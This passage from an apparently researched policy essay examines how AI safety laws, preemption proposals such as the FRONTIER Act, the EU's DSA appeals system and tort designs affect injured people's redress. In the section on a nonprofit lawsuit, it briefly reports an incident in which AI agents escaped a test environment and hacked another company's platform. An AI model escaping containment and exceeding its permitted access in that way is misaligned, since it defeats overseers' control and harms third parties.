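That would have covered much more ordinary harm than SB 3444 did. A family suing over a chatbot's part in a suicide might have had to overcome the company's certificate. A borrower who was denied a loan would probably have been unaffected, because she loses money but suffers no injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee. McNerney also wrote SB 7 and SB 947, the bills on automated decisions about workers, so his interest in a safe harbor did not stop him from seeking rights for individuals.

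The federal RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis in June 2025, would protect developers from liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their software to serve a client and a software error harms that client. Developers would have to publish a description of the model and the instructions that shape its behavior, and tell professionals about its known weaknesses. They would still be liable for reckless or deliberate misconduct.

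Under the RISE Act, a patient could still sue her doctor. But if software misread her scan and the doctor reasonably relied on it, the doctor might not have been negligent, and the patient might have nobody to recover damages from. A bank's scoring tool probably falls outside the bill, because the bank isn't providing a professional service to the applicant. Congress has not passed the RISE Act, but of these three bills it would weaken claims over everyday mistakes the most, and its conditions have little to do with catastrophe.

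### The nuclear bargain

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 shows that a law can limit liability and also help compensate victims. Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, but insurers would not cover the largest possible accidents. The act originally capped liability at $560 million per accident, of which the government would provide up to $500 million.

Later amendments moved most of the cost to the industry. Each plant now carries about $500 million of insurance. If damages exceed that, the operators of all large reactors must contribute to a common fund, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. In a serious accident, the operator can also lose its usual defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to PPC Land.

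A Price-Anderson fund could pay the whole loss from a $10 billion disaster, whereas SB 3444 would have given victims no fund and a protected developer would have paid nothing. Even under Price-Anderson, victims of a $100 billion accident would depend on Congress to provide more money. Weil warns against copying the nuclear model for AI before regulators know which precautions work. He thinks covering the largest AI risks without the strict regulation that nuclear plants face would amount to giving up on reducing them.

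### How a safety law can end a lawsuit

Preemption can take away a person's claim even if a law never mentions immunity. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure, and he and his wife sued the manufacturer under New York law. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter after a detailed review. A 1976 law bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the duties behind an ordinary negligence claim count as such requirements, so the Riegels lost. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke federal rules and state law provides a matching claim.

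Congress passed the 1976 law to make medical devices safer after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, had injured thousands of women. More than thirty years later, the same law prevented an injured patient from suing. This is the best precedent supporting the fear that a safety regime could remove injured people's remedies.

*Wyeth v. Levine*, decided a year later, reached the opposite result. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the Supreme Court upheld her award for inadequate warnings. Congress had not written a preemption clause for claims about prescription drugs, and the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. Whether federal safety approval ends state claims therefore depends largely on what Congress writes about them.

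### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) finds that the draft's safety duties closely follow those in California, New York and Illinois. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and pay for regular outside audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model.

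The draft seems written to avoid the problem in *Riegel*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* states that the draft does not preempt common law remedies, such as negligence claims, or laws on the use of AI. The draft's one immunity protects auditors from claims over losses caused by models they have audited. A victim could therefore sue a developer for carelessness, but not an auditor who carelessly approved the developer's precautions.

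The federal duties would apply to a few frontier developers, but the bar on state laws would cover the development of any AI model, including a bank's scoring tool.

Suppose a state responds to the 10,000 wrongful refusals with two laws. The first requires the bank to tell applicants about the tool and to have an employee reconsider a refusal. The second requires the tool's developer to test it for errors before selling it and to design it to record the reasons for each score. The June draft would probably leave the first law in place because it regulates use, but preempt the second because it regulates development, even though the developer would owe no safety duties under the federal act. The applicant would keep her right to human review, but the reviewer might have no record of why the tool gave her a low score. Hearing officers in Colorado and Texas had that problem in the benefits cases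 Citron described.

Laws often mix duties on developers and users, and judges would have to decide which parts survive preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects them to look at a law's effect as well as its wording. He cites a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. By the same reasoning, a state rule addressed to banks would still be preempted if the banks could obey it only by having an AI tool rebuilt.

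Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's 2026 act and some of California's rules on automated decisions. That prediction may be too broad for the parts that matter most to a borrower. A lender can notify her, correct her data and arrange a human review without changing how the tool is built, so a court could strike down only the duties on developers. But if a lender challenged the whole act, the lawsuit might last for much of the three-year period, and the borrower would not know until it ended whether she could rely on her rights.

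### Trading like for like

Bullock, who works on AI safety at the Institute for Law & AI, would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption. Under this approach, Congress would adopt federal rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, and displace state rules only on those subjects.

He favors federal rules because, he argues, states lack the staff and legal powers to make their own laws work well. In California, xAI complies by publishing a plan that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, which rewards auditors who cause little trouble. The Illinois law gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules against this. The June draft would have let a federal agency license auditors and regulate their conflicts of interest.

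Bullock nevertheless thought the draft would do more harm than good as written. It might preempt state laws on children's use of chatbots without giving children any federal protection in return. It would also block stronger laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029, when AI may be much more dangerous.

The sponsors mainly argue that developers need one set of rules. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan promises developers a "single, clear national standard", and Representative Scott Peters contrasts this with "a fifty-state patchwork". The argument is reasonable, but the savings from a single standard might be modest so far because the three state frontier laws are similar.

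### A narrower bill in July

Obernolte and Trahan moved most of the way to Bullock's position in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which they introduced on 23 July. The bill would stop states from putting new duties on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits of that risk, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how companies use AI through civil rights, consumer protection and privacy laws. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law they want to displace.

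Both laws in the loan example would probably survive this version, since testing a scoring tool for errors has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. However, the preemption section covers reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". A developer might argue that this includes a duty to report discrimination, although the listed examples all concern much larger dangers. The section also protects "generally applicable laws" but, unlike the June summary, does not name common law remedies. Negligence is a generally applicable law, so injured people's claims should survive, but after *Riegel* it would be wiser to name those remedies.

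Safety advocates have other objections. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, several noticed that state laws would be preempted before the federal system was ready. Large developers would have at least a year to publish their plans, and the advocacy group ARI expects the market for auditors to take years to develop. The bill also lets officials raise the 10^26-operation threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend the bill to capable models trained with less compute. States probably could not cover those models with their own disclosure rules.

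The FRONTIER Act gives developers a strong form of redress. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the suspension. It could then demand a hearing, see the information behind the order, and receive a decision within thirty days of applying. The government would have to justify the suspension, and the developer could challenge a final order in court. This procedure covers all four steps of redress, while no state in the earlier comparison offers all four to a refused borrower. The sponsors evidently thought a law could take catastrophe seriously and still provide a prompt individual hearing.

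### Preemption with little in return

Supporters of preemption have also sought it while offering few or no safety duties in return. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. It covered laws restricting AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, so it would probably have blocked a state right to have a person review a loan refusal. An analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website warned that victims of sexually explicit deepfakes would lose state rights to sue. Another document there claimed that lending algorithms would escape state consumer finance law altogether. That was probably an exaggeration, because the moratorium exempted generally applicable laws. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

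President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. His December 2025 executive order used federal funding and enforcement against them, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* describes. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make enforcing one expensive, and the Justice Department later joined x.AI's case against Colorado. In March 2026 the White House published a nonbinding legislative framework urging Congress to preempt state laws on AI development.

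| Federal proposal | Safety duties | State laws it would block | Would a state right to human review of a loan refusal survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Most laws aimed at AI or automated decisions | Probably not |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Few | Laws on AI development | Probably |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Disclosure, incident reports and audits | Laws specifically regulating model development | Probably, but with some risk |
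| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The same, plus emergency suspensions | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Yes |

In this table, the proposals with the most safety duties threaten decision rights least. The bargaining claim predicts the opposite if developers demand more immunity or preemption for each safety duty they accept. The moratorium also shows that companies and their allies wanted preemption before anyone offered them safety rules in exchange.

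However, they failed to get it on those terms. Bullock recounts that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, and that Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Fear of large-scale harm may therefore have won support that preemption could not attract alone. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* describes an earlier debate among safety advocates over whether to strike such a deal. This is the best evidence for the bargaining claim, but the resulting FRONTIER Act would mainly displace state safety laws under which injured people can't sue anyway.

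Congress had not adopted any of these proposals by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). This may make broad preemption less likely, though Trahan's support shows that some Democrats will accept a narrower version in return for safety rules.

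The SECURE Data Act, a federal privacy bill, may be a greater threat to someone refused a loan. Fitzgerald (2026), testifying for the privacy group EPIC in June, argued that weak rules with broad preemption would be worse than no federal privacy law. EPIC campaigns for stricter rules, but its concern is justified if the bill preempts state law as broadly as EPIC says. The bill could displace state rights to question an automated decision, such as the one in Minnesota's privacy law.

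## Laws that combine risk limits with individual remedies

Members of Congress have mostly treated safety rules and people's right to sue as things to trade for each other. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, combines risk rules for companies with complaint rights for users. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, and there are now figures on how often users win. A Council of Europe treaty and a South Korean statute are attempts at a similar combination for AI, and legal scholars have proposed several others.

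### Risk duties and appeals under the DSA

The DSA's risk rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) equates this threshold with a tenth of the EU population. Each year these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including illegal content, harm to children and threats to free expression. They must reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

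The resulting reports are public but of little use to someone with a complaint. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls them "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and its publisher built an AI search tool to help people read them.

The DSA also gives individual users rights of their own. If Instagram suspends a baker's account, it must give her reasons and tell her how to challenge them. She has six months to complain to the company for free, and it can't leave the answer entirely to software. She can also go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. According to the Czech regulator CTU's page *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, the body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in a complex case, and she can still go to court at any time. If the platform's breach of the DSA cost her money, she can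 also seek compensation.

### How often users win

Most successful challenges to platform decisions are resolved within the platform. The European Commission counts 165 million decisions that users have appealed internally since the DSA began to apply. Platforms reversed 30 percent of them, or about 50 million, which is more than any court system could have corrected. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, adds up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that they reversed 39 percent of 45.3 million complaints at least in part. The platforms supply these figures, and TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of the total. People also appeal when they think they have a good case, so the reversal rate doesn't show how often platforms are wrong in general.

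The outside bodies are much smaller but growing quickly. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) records 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026) report what happened in 2025 at User Rights, a Berlin body where two of them work.

| Body and measure | Result |
|---|---|
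| Appeals Centre Europe: platform decisions overturned when reviewers saw the content | 74 percent |
| User Rights: platform decisions found unjustified | 84.4 percent |
| User Rights: content ended up as the body recommended, all platforms | 64.9 percent |
| The same, TikTok | Almost 90 percent |
| The same, Meta | About 13 percent |
| User Rights: complainant got what they wanted, TikTok | 69 percent |
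| The same, LinkedIn | 53 percent |
| The same, Meta | Below 7 percent |

The 84.4 percent figure makes users' cases look stronger than they were. In disputes over restricted content, User Rights made 66 percent of its decisions without the information it needed from the platform, and it found for the user in nearly all of those. The 74 percent figure from Appeals Centre Europe is a better guide to how often platforms were wrong because it excludes such default decisions.

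The figures for Meta are the most troubling. User Rights turned away 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received. It turned away about half of these because the dispute fell outside the DSA's rules. If it turned away Meta's users at the same rate, fewer than 4 in 100 who filed a case got what they wanted.

Platforms must engage with out-of-court dispute bodies in good faith, but they can ignore the bodies' decisions, which aren't binding. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that legislators feared binding decisions would privatise the courts. The bodies can also have trouble getting evidence. Appeals Centre Europe asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content in a year and received two.

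### Who should pay for an appeal?

All eleven certified bodies are currently free for users, and the platform pays even if it wins. Sullivan and colleagues think this encourages bodies to compete for volume instead of quality. They describe a laboratory experiment in which Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had participants play a game that imitated content moderation. Outside dispute settlement made the platforms' decisions more accurate, but its rulings were binding and complainants paid a substantial fee, which the platform refunded if the complaint succeeded. The final DSA made the rulings non-binding and the fee optional and nominal, and competition for users has since reduced the fee to zero.

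Sullivan and colleagues run a working group for the platforms that pay these bills, so they have an interest in reducing disputes. Still, a refundable fee addresses a real problem. In the scoring tool example, appeals were worth their cost only because wrongly refused applicants appealed much more often than rightly refused ones. A refundable €10 fee should discourage weak claims more than strong ones, since people with strong claims expect to get the money back. It would also discourage some people with valid claims who are poor or unsure of themselves.

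### Regulators can enforce the right to appeal

The DSA's risk rules and individual remedies support each other to some extent. Eder and colleagues note that the law includes implementing dispute bodies' decisions among the ways a large platform can reduce systemic risk. Appeals Centre Europe wants its cases to serve as a "heatmap" of such risks, so the baker's dispute could help a regulator notice a fault that affects thousands of accounts.

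The regulator can also make appeals easier. On 30 November 2026 the Commission bound Meta to its commitments on how users report content and challenge moderation decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Meta has four months to comply. The case took 31 months, which is slow for such a simple change, but no individual user could have obtained it.

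In November, the Commission also published an outside study of the dispute bodies, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*. It concludes that the system works but still needs clearer rules and better cooperation. It identifies five problem areas: which platform decisions users can challenge, how platforms share information, whether they tell users about the bodies, who pays, and whether platforms carry out the bodies' rulings.

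The DSA therefore shows that risk regulation doesn't have to crowd out individual redress. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic-risk framing, though, because most of the systemic risks it covers are everyday harms on a large scale.

### ChatGPT gains only the risk duties

On 31 August 2026 the Commission classed ChatGPT, a frontier developer's best-known product, as a very large search engine under the DSA (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for that class. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the new duties as risk assessment, risk reduction, audits, access to data and transparency reports.

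The list does not include appeals. The DSA's rights to complain internally and to take a dispute to an outside body apply to online platforms, which it treats separately from search engines. If ChatGPT's search answers falsely describe a man as a fraudster, the designation doesn't let him take the dispute to Appeals Centre Europe. He can still use defamation law and the GDPR's right to correct inaccurate data.

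Legislators settled the categories in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so concern about powerful AI can't explain the gap, although a critic could say the law's risk rules are growing without its remedies. Closing the gap would be an easy improvement for the EU.

### A treaty with remedies and risk management

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it, which had not happened by the end of 2025.

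Article 16 requires governments to ensure that AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are assessed and reduced, and to consider whether to ban some uses. Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies. People must be able to get enough information to contest a decision that AI made or substantially influenced, and they must be able to complain to a competent authority. Both articles apply together, so a government that manages risk well must still provide remedies.

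The convention's promises are limited. Article 14 requires remedies only to the extent that a country's other international obligations already do. A government must apply the convention's rules to public bodies, such as a benefits agency, but may deal with private ones, such as banks, through "other appropriate measures" of its choice. The convention does not cover national security work.

A borrower who is refused a loan could not sue her bank under the AI convention. She would need a national law that put it into effect, and if that law were weak, the convention creates no court to hear her case. In a member country, she might be able to bring a case against the state at the European Court of Human Rights, but she would have to bring it under the European Convention on Human Rights and would normally have to try the national courts first. For now, the AI convention is mainly useful to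 people drafting national laws.

### South Korea puts both in one statute

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers to assess and reduce risks and prepare for safety incidents if their models meet conditions set by decree, including a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. When the act took effect, officials said that no existing model met all the conditions.

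The same act regulates "high-impact" AI, whatever its size, in areas such as health care, hiring and loan assessment. Companies that provide it must manage its risks, plan how to explain its results, protect users and keep a person in charge of it. One of the act's general principles is that affected people should be able to get a meaningful explanation where this is technically and reasonably possible.

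The act's weakness is that its protections are for "users". In January 2026, Korean civil society groups objected that this term covers the hospitals, banks and public offices that use AI, not the patients and borrowers it affects. If a bank buys a scoring tool, the act may require the developer to give the bank an explanation but not require the bank to give one to the borrower. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

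Individuals in South Korea can get more from an older law than from the AI Basic Act. Since 2020, the country's credit information statute has let people ask whether software assessed them and which criteria and data mattered most. They can also submit information in their favour, correct errors and ask for a new assessment. A separate privacy rule, in force since March 2024, lets people seek an explanation of fully automated decisions and, in some cases, refuse them. The AI Basic Act added little to these rights but left them in place, so adding a compute threshold evidently did not require South Korea to give them up.

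### Opening safety records to claimants

American courts can already order a developer to disclose its safety records in many cases. A statute could make those records more useful to injured people by requiring developers to keep them for ten years and letting a court assume that a missing record would have helped the claimant. The EU's new product liability rules work similarly when a manufacturer withholds evidence.

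Storing records costs little, but testers who expect a hostile lawyer to read their report may leave out their worst suspicions. Under American aviation law, people suing for damages can use federal accident investigators' factual findings, but not their conclusions about the probable cause. An AI law could likewise open test results and incident logs to claimants while protecting the staff's opinions.

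Security is a more serious objection. A test report may contain the instructions that defeated a model's safeguards, or details of a nerve agent that the model helped to design. A judge could restrict such material to vetted lawyers and experts and give the claimant a summary. But vetting and experts are expensive, and some material may be too dangerous to leave the developer's building even under those restrictions. Security would not justify hiding why a bank refused a loan, because a reason such as a short employment history is not dangerous to disclose.

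### Safety compliance as evidence, not immunity

Illinois's failed SB 3444 would have granted immunity for safety compliance. American negligence law usually treats compliance with a safety statute as evidence in the defendant's favour, but not as a complete defence, while a violation can establish carelessness. A frontier AI law could include these rules explicitly.

If a developer followed its safety plan but ignored a new warning that the plan didn't cover, a jury could weigh both facts. But the developer can't know before a trial whether it did enough, and it has to pay lawyers even if it wins.

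Companies will object that they have less reason to accept safety rules if they get no protection from liability in return. That is a fair point about voluntary certification, such as the scheme in California's SB 813, but it has little force against compulsory duties, which companies must meet anyway. A harder problem is that developers largely write their own safety plans, so compliance with a vague plan proves very little. Courts should give compliance more weight if an outsider set the standard and checked that the developer met it.

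### Punitive damages for near misses

In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil proposed addressing the judgment-proof problem by having courts add punitive damages to the victim's compensation after a near miss. The punitive damages would be based on the much larger harm that could have happened.

Take again the $50 billion developer whose model has a 2 percent chance of causing $500 billion of harm. It could not pay $450 billion of that, so the expected unpaid loss is $9 billion. Suppose the model also has a 30 percent chance of causing a near miss, and never causes both. The right award is then:

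punitive damages = expected unpaid loss ÷ chance of a near miss = $9 billion ÷ 0.3 = $30 billion

The developer now faces the full $10 billion of expected harm, with $9 billion through near misses and $1 billion through the disaster itself. The $2 billion safety measure halves the chance of disaster, so it would save the developer $5 billion, provided courts reduce the award to match the lower risk. The developer would then buy the measure, which it refused to do when it faced only ordinary damages.

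This works only if near misses are common enough, which in this example means at least nine times as likely as the disaster. If the chance of a near miss were 10 percent, the award would have to be $90 billion, which the company couldn't pay. The scheme would not cover a model that fails without warning.

The law is also a large obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for conduct worse than carelessness, a condition Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss caused $100 million of injuries, a $30 billion award would be 300 times the compensation. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never occurred, and experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a hundred.

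Despite these problems, Weil's idea links risk reduction and individual redress unusually closely, because one injured person's lawsuit would protect everyone else. The victim could receive a very large windfall, although a legislature could direct most of it to a public fund.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. This would let victims collect even if the developer went bankrupt, and it would give insurers a reason to check a model's safety.

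For the $2 billion safety measure to pay for itself without punitive damages, the developer's assets and insurance together would have to reach $200 billion, because halving a 2 percent risk saves 1 percent of whatever the company and its insurer would pay. Insurance would have to provide $150 billion of that, more than nine times the pool behind American nuclear plants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from a November lawsuit against AI developers, cites a stock market filing in which Anthropic itself warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

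Insurers are better at covering smaller, more familiar losses. Tran (2026) notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that some already sell cover for chatbot errors. A rule requiring insurance for hiring or credit software might therefore be easier to introduce than one for frontier models. Its main disadvantage would be the premiums, which a large bank would hardly notice but a small software company might be unable to afford.

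Tran looks to Europe's nuclear treaties for a way to cover larger losses in layers. Under the Paris Convention, the operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the national government at least €500 million, and the member countries together at least €300 million. These minimums add up to €1.5 billion, which would cover 0.3 percent of a $500 billion disaster if a euro is worth a dollar.

The nuclear treaties also make the plant operator responsible without proof of fault and direct all claims to it, so victims know whom to pursue. Germany and Austria objected when countries drafted the Paris Convention, because a supplier whose carelessness caused an accident could escape responsibility. Tran sees a further difficulty in choosing the equivalent of the plant operator for AI. If the law picks the company that sells the finished product, a start-up could end up paying for a flaw in a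 giant developer's model.

### Compensation funds

A fund can pay victims without a finding that anyone was careless. Tran's example is the scheme that the World Health Organization and its partners set up for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines. It offered faster payments and worked even in countries with weak courts, while manufacturers avoided many lawsuits.

The main objection to a fund for AI concerns who pays for it. Vaccination benefits the public, so taxpayers had a reason to support those it injured. If taxpayers also pay for accidents with a company's AI, they bear the losses while the company's owners keep the profits. Tran finds that far fewer scholars support a fund that the state underwrites completely, except where the government is closely involved in the risky activity. A levy on companies avoids shifting the losses to taxpayers, but a flat levy charges careful and careless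 firms the same, so it does nothing to make them safer.

In the loan example, a levy of $20 on each of the million applications would raise $20 million, the total lost by the 10,000 wrongly refused applicants. But they are hard to identify among the 200,000 people whom the lender refused, and paying $2,000 to everyone who was refused would cost $400 million, twenty times as much. A no-fault fund removes the need to prove carelessness, but someone still has to examine the files and decide which refusals were mistakes.

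### A lawsuit over the risk itself

Private plaintiffs can also sue to prevent a catastrophe. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

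The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which people more often use against misleading advertising or hidden fees. The law forbids business practices that break other laws, and they argue that frontier AI development does so by creating a public nuisance, a harm to the community's health or enjoyment of property. Their evidence includes executives' own warnings and recent incidents, such as one in July when AI agents escaped OpenAI's test environment and hacked another company's platform.

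A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to respond to the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted diverted resources as a qualifying loss in 2023, in a case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna, so the argument has a serious basis. Persuading a judge to halt an entire line of research is much harder.

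The suit could also directly test whether a safety law displaces private claims. California courts don't let plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that another statute clearly permits. The developers may argue that SB 53 permits frontier development as long as they publish plans and report incidents. The nonprofits can answer that SB 53 preserves existing rights and remedies. If the developers won that argument, critics would have their best American example yet of a frontier law blocking a claim.

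State governments are seeking similar court orders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from building new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to stop the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Their complaints also allege that ChatGPT coached people to harm themselves or others, so the same lawsuits address both individual injuries and very large risks.

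Private lawsuits can also be used against caution. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September antitrust case in which the plaintiffs claim that the companies coordinated a slowdown in AI development and may have harmed paying subscribers. Different groups of plaintiffs could therefore sue a developer for going too fast and for agreeing to slow down.

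### The step each design leaves unsolved

The nonprofits have asked only for an order about future conduct, so even if they win, nobody already injured would be paid. Each of the other designs also fails at least one of the four steps of redress.

| Design | Main step left unsolved | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Receiving a decision | Platforms can ignore the outside body |
| Council of Europe convention | Receiving a decision | National law determines what an authority can order |
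| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Starting a claim | A bank that buys AI may not have to tell the borrower |
| Safety records for claimants | Starting a claim | Records help only someone who already suspects harm |
| Compliance as evidence | Obtaining evidence | The claimant must still find out what the developer did |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Starting a claim | A near miss that injures nobody has no plaintiff |
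| Compulsory insurance | Obtaining evidence | The victim must still prove that the developer is liable |
| Compensation fund | Obtaining evidence | The victim must still show that AI caused the loss |
| Public Citizen's lawsuit | Receiving a decision | An order to stop development compensates no one |

Combining designs would fill some of these gaps. A law could require lenders to tell every applicant they refuse about their software, as Colorado does, and to name a free outside body that hears appeals. That body would need to be able to see the lender's records and order a new decision, powers the DSA's bodies lack. Lenders would bear the cost, and frontier developers' safety duties could stay unchanged.
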